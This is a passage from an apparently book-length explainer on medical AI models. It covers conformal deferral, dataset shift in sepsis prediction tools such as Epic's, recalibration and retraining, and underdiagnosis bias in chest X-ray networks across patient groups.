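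Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, show how this could go wrong in a clinic. They applied a model that predicts two-year survival in lung cancer to 123 patients from another cohort, 28 of whom died. The method released patients without human review if their prediction set contained only survival. At first it sent everyone to review. After the researchers adjusted the scores to the local death rate, it sent only 42.5% to review and coverage was 91%, but it released 39% of the patients who went on to die.

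Using a separate threshold for deaths reduced that figure to 1.7%, mainly by sending 95.6% of patients back to review. A 90% threshold for deaths requires at least nine deaths in the calibration group, which had about seven on average. With fewer than nine, the method cannot rule out death for any patient. These figures are averages over 200 random divisions of the same small cohort, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere, but any hospital that calibrates a tool for a rare outcome would face the same shortage of cases.

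A new population breaks the exchangeability assumption. Hasan and colleagues calibrated a retinopathy network on Indian photographs and tested it on Messidor-2, which comes from another part of the world. With a 90% target, a standard method covered only 63% of patients, and one that lists only neighbouring grades of severity covered 68%. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, reports about 85% coverage across cohorts with a 95% target, even after correcting for the shift.

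Local calibration can restore the coverage guarantee. With 1,000 labelled images from the new source, the ensemble in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reached 90.2% coverage against a target of 90%. Collecting that many labels is feasible for blood cells but much harder for rare tumours, and the hospital would have to collect new ones after any important change in its patients or equipment.

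### What deferral catches and what it leaves

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues that used 41,469 past screening examinations from Utrecht. They set the AI's thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The AI deferred 61.9% of examinations to the usual two radiologists and decided the rest alone. This combination detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every examination.

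When the AI was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for the radiologists. RSNA shows the only cancer detected at screening that the AI would have confidently missed, an early one in a 52-year-old woman. The first of her two radiologists had also judged the breast normal. The result is encouraging, but both halves of the data came from one screening unit, so the study did not test the AI under dataset shift. Verboom herself would like a prospective trial.

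Deferring a small share of cases can also catch many errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, withholding 1.8% of predictions removed 35.3% of the errors. On these figures, about two-thirds of the withheld predictions were wrong, so the confidence score was informative. However, nearly two-thirds of the errors remained among the answers the software gave. The researchers also did not document which data they used to choose the thresholds.

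*From Classification to Clinical Trust* shows why confident errors are hard to remove. A network for brain MRI made 19 errors on 450 test scans, 15 of them with more than 90% confidence. Sending every scan below 90% confidence to a doctor would have meant reviewing 15 scans and caught four errors. Yet the network was well calibrated, with an average gap of only 1.65 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. It was right on 96.6% of the 435 scans where its confidence was above 90%. With good calibration, a doctor can estimate roughly how many of those 435 answers are wrong but not which ones. A lung CT network in *MLHNet-Lung* did better, with an average confidence of 48% when it was wrong, though six errors still had more than 70%.

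Accuracy on the cases left after deferral can also be misleading. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a change in image resolution lowered a network's accuracy on images of the digestive tract to 68%. Deferring the 75% of images with the least certain predictions raised accuracy on the rest to 85%, mostly because the network was good at recognising healthy tissue. It still missed 39% of the abnormal images that it kept.

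For the liver tumours, deferring 30% of scans reduced complete failures from 28.8% of all scans (about 34) to 7.2% of those that remained (six). Much of that gain required no measure of confidence, because the network had marked no tumour on 22 of the 35 deferred scans. Most of the tumours in the deferred scans were small. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that abstention may fall disproportionately on some groups and widen existing disparities. How much this matters depends on how well and how quickly a doctor or a group of radiologists reviews the deferred cases.

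Language models can state their confidence in words or percentages, but these statements have been a weak basis for deferral. The models may also answer the same question differently on another attempt. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* tested advice on stopping unnecessary medicines. The model's stated confidence never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong, and abstention improved its accuracy only slightly. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text on brain MRI, found that a change in the mix of diagnoses can disrupt a deferral rule based on stated confidence. A hospital adopting such a rule would need to check it on its own mix of patients.

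## What happens when a model meets a new hospital?

A threshold or temperature chosen at one hospital suits the patients and equipment there at the time. The next hospital may have older patients, a different brand of scanner and staff who order different tests, but the model's parameters stay the same. Dataset shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

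Much of the best evidence comes from sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that scores every patient's risk of sepsis around the clock. Most of the models below are not neural networks but logistic regressions or ensembles of decision trees, which sort patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. They have the same weakness as neural networks because they also learn from past patients which inputs go with the disease. Imaging networks share this weakness, including the retinopathy network that fell far short of its coverage target on photographs from another part of the world.

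### Three kinds of dataset shift

Let x be a patient's inputs and y be whether the patient has the disease. P(x) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, P(y) is how common the disease is, and P(y|x) is the probability of disease for a patient with inputs x. A diagnostic model estimates P(y|x).

P(x) can change while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a hospital may have more 80-year-olds, even though an 80-year-old with given symptoms and test results has the same risk there as anywhere else. A perfect model would still estimate each patient's risk correctly, but a real model tends to be accurate only for the kinds of patients that were common in its training data, so it may do worse if the new hospital has more patients of a rarer kind.

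A disease can become more or less common while looking the same in the people who have it, as pneumonia does between July and January. This changes P(y), the proportion of patients who have the disease.

P(y|x) changes when the same inputs imply a different risk. For example, the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia would fail in a hospital that didn't send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The relation can differ even between departments of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables examined were statistically significantly linked with sepsis in a hospital's emergency department, compared with 37.7% in its intensive care unit. Some of that gap may only reflect the number of patients, since small groups produce fewer significant results.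 Lactate, a blood measurement, was the only variable with a consistent link in all nine departments.

These categories overlap, because a change in P(y) also changes P(y|x). That effect is predictable and a single correction can fix it, but other changes in P(y|x) are harder to deal with. A hospital can detect a change in P(x) by comparing its inputs with the training data, but to detect a change in P(y|x) it has to learn its patients' actual diagnoses.

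### How disease frequency changes the meaning of an alert

A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity gives 180 true and 80 false alarms among 1,000 patients if 20% of them have the disease, so its positive predictive value is 69%. If only 2% have the disease, it gives 18 true and 98 false alarms, and its positive predictive value falls to 16%.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49, a probability of 16%.

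A similar calculation corrects the probability a network gives for a patient. Suppose the network that gave the man with the cough a 62% chance of pneumonia was calibrated for a hospital where 20% of patients have it. In a clinic where 2% have it, the odds of pneumonia before seeing the film are about 12 times lower. Dividing his odds (0.62 to 0.38) by 12 gives a probability of about 12%. A doctor who treats anyone above 30% would use the same film to treat him in the hospital but not in the clinic.

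This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. Patients at a clinic often have milder disease with fainter signs, so sensitivity would probably fall too.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a logistic regression that scores patients for sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

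Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model in its documents. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation, on about 38,500 hospitalisations. They found an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. On these figures, in every 1,000 hospitalisations the model flagged about 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis and about 160 patients without it.

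Much of the gap probably arose because Epic and the University of Michigan team evaluated the model differently. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic took its labels from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not consider Epic's analysis wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 is therefore a poor measure of how a new hospital alone affects a model's performance.

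Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how the model's accuracy varied with the timing of the data. It was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the model's accuracy before tests or treatment to a coin toss. The researchers suspected that some of the inputs reflected doctors' suspicion of sepsis, as an antibiotic order does. This kind of leak makes a model depend on local habits, since doctors elsewhere may order the same tests earlier, later or for other reasons. Epic replied that organisations with different workflows had published evidence of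 benefits to patients.

Results from two public emergency departments in Houston also suggest that the alerts came too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits in 2023. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. Alerts for patients who were already septic count as false alarms in that figure; 31.4% of alerts were for patients who had sepsis at some point during their hospital stay.

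Researchers compared nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters, to find out why the Epic sepsis model's results varied so much. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick people.

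### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, an ensemble of decision trees that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it to local data. The original version ran in the background on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version. This is good evidence of improvement, because the patients and the definition of sepsis were the same for both, but it doesn't show how much came from the local adjustment.

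| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median stay (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

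The AUCs differ partly because the patients differ. The two systems with the highest AUCs had a median stay of about five hours, so many of their patients went home soon and were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers retrained the new version on local patients and tested it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to staff. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a hospital most needs the warning.

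Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The definition affected the AUC almost as much as the hospital did in the study by Wong and colleagues. Comparisons between studies that define sepsis differently should therefore carry little weight.

Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score in that hour until a count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest would mean detecting about 42% of the hospital's patients with sepsis. Few of the excluded patients could have had much warning anyway, since they were septic within an hour of arriving.

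The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the usual way of testing it counts each patient once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with counting predictions throughout the stay. It used 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where the model ran without local adjustment. The AUC was 0.86 when each patient was counted once and 0.62 when predictions were counted throughout the stay. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

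The first method overstates the model's performance in two ways. If a patient gets a false alarm on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the method ignores the false alarm. Patients without sepsis also stay a median of about five hours, compared with nearly seven days for those with it, so they have less time to set off an alarm. The second method is closer to doctors' experience because they respond to single alerts, but its results depend on how long before sepsis an alert can come and still count as correct. Both studies found that most alerts were false.

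The Tufts data also show that the frequency calculation can mislead when specificity differs between groups. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, so with the same specificity, a far larger share of the older patients' alerts would have been right. Instead, their positive predictive value was lower (13.7% compared with 22.9%) because specificity was only 67.8% in the older group, compared with 99.2% in the younger one.

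### A blood-pressure model that failed elsewhere

In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) tested whether a model transfers between hospitals that measure the same things. Their models were ensembles of decision trees that estimate a patient's average blood pressure from other measurements. They trained the ensembles on intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and tested them on 1,060 patients in eICU, which covers many US hospitals.

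The researchers measured accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the model's total squared error divided by the total squared error from predicting the group's average for every test patient. R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse. With 22 inputs, R² for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) was 0.248 in MIMIC-III and −0.024 in eICU. Six of those inputs were missing from eICU, and the researchers had filled them with typical values from MIMIC-III, so they trained another model on only the 16 inputs that both databases recorded, including age, heart rate, temperature and common blood tests. Its R² was 0.214 in MIMIC-III and −0.115 in eICU.

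The model's R² scores in eICU with 16 and 22 inputs are not directly comparable, although Azam and Singh treat the lower score with 16 as evidence that missing inputs were not the main problem. The model's typical error was smaller with 16 inputs than with 22 (17.3 and 18.7 mmHg), yet its R² was worse. This can happen only if blood pressure varied less among the test patients in the 16-input run, so the two runs can't have used the same patients. Still, the model was worse than a simple average even when no inputs were missing.

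The researchers inferred three causes from differences between the databases but didn't test them one by one. First, hospitals record the same measurements differently, with their own laboratory ranges, drug codes and frequency of readings. Second, their patients differ in age, diagnosis and severity, which changes how the measurements relate to blood pressure. Third, staff who take readings by hand may do so because a patient looks unwell, while a monitor takes them regardless, so the same set of readings can mean different things. The first and third causes could plausibly explain why a model fails on inputs that look familiar.

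If only the mix of patients, P(x), had changed between MIMIC-III and eICU, giving extra weight to the MIMIC-III patients who most resembled those in eICU should have helped. R² was still −0.141, which suggests that the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes, P(y|x), differed too. The model explained only about a quarter of the variation even at its original hospital, so a stronger model might lose less accuracy at a new one.

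### How much accuracy do models usually lose?

Too few models have been tested at new hospitals to give a confident answer. Azam and Singh cite a 2025 review by Rockenschaub and colleagues, which found that only 84 of 572 studies (14.7%) of prediction in intensive care tested their models at geographically separate hospitals. Azam and Singh put the average loss of performance in such tests at 20–40% but don't name the measure. It is very unlikely to be the AUC, because a 40% fall from 0.85 would leave 0.51, which is almost chance. The 20–40% figure can't be used to predict how a particular tool will perform.

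A model can perform worse at a new hospital even when the disease is defined the same way at both. *Machine Learning Model to Identify Sepsis Patients in the Emergency Department* describes an ensemble of decision trees with an AUC of 0.86 on held-out patients. It performed worse at a second hospital, although the researchers used the same criteria for sepsis there. About 29% of the patients at the second hospital had sepsis, compared with 21% at the first, and the two hospitals provided different levels of care.

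### Change over time at one hospital

A model can gradually lose accuracy at its own hospital when the hospital replaces a scanner, changes laboratory supplier or opens a cancer ward, or when a new virus arrives. Engineers call this drift.

Dutta and colleagues kept their sepsis model unchanged from mid-March to the end of August 2024, calculated its AUC each week, and found no drift. The test lasted less than six months and didn't include a winter, and it can't show how the model would perform after several years.

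A model can also change the data that hospitals later use to test it. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires failing organs, a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient meets the definition and the alert counts as correct. The opposite error can occur if an alert leads to treatment so early that the organs never fail, because the alert then counts as a false alarm.

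Wong and colleagues considered this risk small in their study because the sepsis rate didn't change when the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The second reason is weaker than it looks because the old alerts may already have influenced how often doctors ordered cultures, in which case a stable sepsis rate would not reveal the effect.

### What local recalibration and retraining can repair

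The simplest fix is for each hospital to set its own alert threshold. For the revised sepsis model, Epic recommended starting at a score of 25. In the table above, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. Local thresholds avoid such differences, but they can't make the alerts more accurate at a given sensitivity.

Recalibration suits a model that still ranks patients well but consistently overstates or understates their risk. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, for example, describes a test of a Dutch model for primary care patients on 440 patients at a teaching hospital, 163 of whom had sepsis. One version had an AUC of 0.84, but sepsis was 1.5 times as common as it predicted, which means it predicted only about 109 cases. Adding a constant to every logit would correct the predicted total.

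Recalibration helps little if the model ranks patients poorly. In the blood-pressure study, fitting a straight line to the model's predictions raised R² from −0.170 to 0.024, which removed the systematic error but left a model that explained about 2% of the variation. Azam and Singh describe fitting that line on MIMIC-III patients, so they did not test how well a correction based on local patients would work.

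Retraining changes the model's parameters and can teach it a new relation between inputs and disease, but it needs far more data. Dutta and colleagues used about 250,000 local encounters, which a group of nine hospitals accumulated in five months. A small hospital would need years to collect as many, and by then the oldest might be out of date.

It is hard to tell from the sepsis studies whether retraining is worth the effort. Without it, the revised Epic model reached an AUC of 0.86 per patient at Tufts, in the middle of the range that Wong and colleagues found with local adjustment. Per prediction, the retrained model at Mass General Brigham reached 0.84, much better than the unadjusted model's 0.62 at Tufts. But Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged it, which may be a harder test. Neither study ran both versions on the same patients,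 which a fair comparison would require.

Retraining can also teach a model the habits of local doctors. When Dutta and colleagues used only predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactate test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Restricting the data to the time before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference. The evidence is therefore mixed, but the retrained model may still depend partly on what doctors already suspect. If so, it would need retraining again whenever they changed their routine.

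### Models that kept their accuracy

Some models have performed well despite large changes. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes one that used only blood pressure, temperature, age, heart rate and white cell count. Its developers trained it on emergency visits from 2006 to 2008 and tested it on 93,733 visits in 2009 and 2010, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. The AUC was 0.953, with a sensitivity of 76.4% and a false alarm rate of 4.7%. Only about 4 in 1,000 training visits involved severe sepsis, and if it was equally rare later, only about 6% of alerts were correct.

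*Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) describes a set of models that still performed well during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers trained them on emergency visits to five health systems from 2016 to early 2020, and the models' AUC was above 0.92 on visits from 2021 and 2022. The researchers excluded children who already had sepsis in the first four hours of their visit, so the models could not score well merely by recognising existing sepsis.

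Both tests took place in later years at the health systems that had supplied the training data. There is less evidence that models transfer to a different organisation. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a model from Duke University's hospitals in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. Wong and colleagues cite that study when they list the Duke model among those whose reported AUCs are generally higher than Epic's.

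The successful models had better labels than the first Epic model, which used billing codes. Reviewers confirmed the cases in the older study by reading charts, and the children's study used published clinical criteria. Epic's revised model also adopted a clinical definition of sepsis. The older model relied on a few basic measurements that hospitals take from nearly every emergency patient. The children's data came from both specialist and community hospitals, and the researchers had put the records into a common format. These are reasonable features to look for in a tool, but no study has varied them one at a time, and the blood-pressure model failed even though most of its 16 inputs were just as basic.

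## Which patients do the models fail most often?

A model that is accurate on average across a hospital's patients can still miss disease more often in some groups. Much of the evidence comes from chest X-rays. Networks trained on them have tended to overlook disease in young patients, women, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

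Researchers have studied three reasons why a model may fail one group of patients more often than others. Developers may have had few training examples from that group, the label may measure illness less well in its members, or the network may recognise the group from the image and use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Each cause needs a different remedy, but error rates alone are rarely enough to identify the cause.

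### Few examples, or fewer sick patients?

Training reduces the average error over all the images, so a group that supplies 2% of them has little influence on the parameters. The network may simply memorise that group's images.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) conducted the main study of unequal error on X-rays, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained a 121-layer network on 707,626 X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and the NIH, using each source separately and all of them together. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the network labels "no finding", meaning that it detected no disease. In the Boston data, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups.

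A shortage of images explains little of this. Women accounted for 48% of the Boston images. At Stanford, patients under 20 accounted for less than 1% of the images, but those aged 20 to 40 were underdiagnosed most often. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 fared worst instead, though the researchers estimated the rate for the over-80s from only 37 images.

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) suggests that the gaps could come from differences between groups in how many patients are healthy. In the Stanford data, 7–9% of women over 40, depending on race, were labelled "no finding", compared with 14–21% of women under 40. A network that has learned this difference gives younger women higher "no finding" scores, even when they are ill. If it uses the same threshold for everyone, it then wrongly classifies more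 of the ill younger women as healthy.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, and correctly argued that random noise could not produce this pattern. But a difference in disease frequency between groups can produce it, so the pattern alone doesn't establish its cause.

The labels add to the uncertainty because software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and its "no finding" labels at Stanford agreed only moderately with radiologists' annotations. If radiologists had overlooked disease in Black patients, the test labels would also omit it, and a network that missed the same disease would look fair. Developers can correct for disease frequency by adjusting thresholds or reweighting the training data, but they would have to relabel the images to correct for overlooked disease.

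Bernhardt and colleagues don't claim that the networks are fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that an ill patient is worse off when software sends them to the back of the queue, whatever the statistical reason. Their study is good evidence that this harm occurs, but only weak evidence of what causes it.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes the same problem in a newer model that learned from images and text together. On the Boston X-rays, its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms, so differences in disease frequency may still explain part of the gap.

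### A label that undercounts illness

Many US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

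The score was well calibrated for predicting cost. At the median score, care for Black patients later cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year because they received less of it. The researchers suggest reasons ranging from transport and work commitments to distrust and discrimination. The score therefore understated how ill Black patients were. As with the asthma rule, testing the model against the same kind of records could not have exposed the problem.

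The researchers estimated that if Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill, the Black share of those automatically identified would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. Their retrained models made a smaller difference. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when they trained a model to predict cost and 26.7% Black when they trained it to predict active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

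This is the least disputed of the three causes. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, reject several common fairness criticisms of medical algorithms but accept this one. They think choosing a better label can fix the problem, at least sometimes. For example, an early heart-risk calculator predicted only coronary heart disease and left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure.

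### Recognising race in an image

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do so, using patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the same source as the training data and 0.96 to 0.98 on those from other hospitals.

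The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation of how the networks identify a patient's race, but didn't find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. They could still identify race in images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays. Cropping or blurring images is therefore unlikely to stop networks from identifying race.

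The finding may not apply to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of race were less accurate, and were unreliable at another institution. There, the networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

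A network that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease, and Gichoya and colleagues measured no new differences in diagnostic accuracy. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether networks that encode patients' demographics also diagnose some groups less accurately. The researchers trained networks to diagnose disease, froze their parameters, and tested how well a simple model could predict patients' age, sex and race from the networks' internal numbers. Networks that held more of this information usually had larger differences between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", and 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs.

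Correlation is weak evidence here, but the team also used training methods that reduce how much a network encodes a patient's group, or that give extra weight to the group for which it performs worst. For enlarged hearts, some of these methods closed a gap of 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults with little loss of AUC. That makes it more likely that the networks were using age. Enlarged hearts are less common in young people, so a network that uses age as a shortcut will miss more of the young patients who have one.

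### Fairness at a second hospital

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays and tested them on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic they examined, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

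One network trained at Stanford had nearly equal underdiagnosis rates for women and men there. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women. The label "No finding" applied to 10% of the Stanford images and 40% of the Boston ones, so the two hospitals' labels may not mean quite the same thing, which could explain some of the change.

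Developers usually can't test a model at every hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues found that models holding the least information about age, sex and race had smaller fairness gaps at new sites, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original site. This is a useful way to choose a model, but it doesn't guarantee fairness at any particular hospital.

*The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) argues that models used on unfamiliar populations often lose more accuracy for some subgroups than for others. The paper discusses software for detecting tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease caused by mineral dust, in southern Africa's former miners. Its claim about subgroups is based on earlier research, so it does not independently confirm the result from Yang and colleagues.

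### Calibration against equal error rates

Even a perfectly calibrated network can miss a larger share of disease in one group than in another. Suppose a network gives every patient a score of either 80% or 20%, those probabilities are correct for old and young alike, and the software flags only the patients who score 80%. It will miss a larger share of the disease in whichever age group has the higher proportion of patients scoring 20%.

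| | 100 older patients | 100 younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score 80% | 50, of whom 40 are ill | 20, of whom 16 are ill |
| Score 20% | 50, of whom 10 are ill | 80, of whom 16 are ill |
| Sensitivity | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| False alarm rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The network misses half of the ill younger patients and a fifth of the ill older ones, although its labels and probabilities are all correct. The younger patients also get fewer false alarms, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same pattern on X-rays.

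*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that this conflict is general. Suppose a share p of a group's patients are ill, with an average score of y for the ill patients and x for the healthy ones. Calibration requires the average score of the whole group to equal p, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If two groups have the same x and y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which would require the network to be certain and correct about every patient.

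The proof applies to scores, and a hospital can set the rules for decisions separately. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that in many settings, a tool can keep its scores calibrated while its yes-or-no decisions have equal error rates across groups. But this may leave some patients worse off. In the example, the software could flag a random 60% of the younger patients who scored 20%. Sensitivity for younger patients would rise to 80%, but their false alarm rate would rise to 62%. To equalise both rates between the groups, the software could leave about a third of the older patients who scored 80% unflagged and flag 8% of the younger patients who scored 20%. Sensitivity would then be 54% in both groups, a large drop for the older patients.

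Yang and colleagues found that, among their "no finding" models, those with more equal error rates across age groups had more unequal calibration, with a correlation of −0.85. Calibration matters more when a doctor reads the probability for the patient in front of them, but if software decides who waits, its rate of missed disease is more important.

### Why small groups escape notice

Suppose a tool finds 18 of 20 ill patients in a small group and 360 of 400 in a large one. Its measured sensitivity is 90% in both, but the 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 97% in the small group and 87% to 93% in the large one. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true sensitivity in about 95% of repeated tests. If the true sensitivity in the small group were only 75%, the tool would still find at least 18 of the 20 ill patients about one time in eleven.

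The difference is also hard to see in the overall figure. If the tool found only 14 of the 20, its sensitivity across all 420 ill patients would still be 89%.

Only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity, so even a large test can contain very few useful cases from a small group. If a group makes up 2% of patients and 5% of the group has the disease, developers need 20,000 test patients to get 20 cases from that group, and 400,000 to get 400.

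Dividing patients by several characteristics makes the shortage worse. The Boston data had two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three kinds of insurance, which makes 180 combinations. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues omitted subgroups with 15 or fewer members. Only 0.3% of the images with known race came from Native American patients. An alarming result in one small subgroup may also be due to chance, since with a 95% confidence interval for each of 180 subgroups, about nine would miss the true value.

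Researchers often lack the data to compare patient groups. Around 100,000 of the Boston X-rays had no record of race or insurance, and four of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used don't include race. Gichoya and colleagues left out Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded them inconsistently. The lack of reported failures in these groups is therefore weak evidence that the models work well for them.

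### Separate thresholds and separate models

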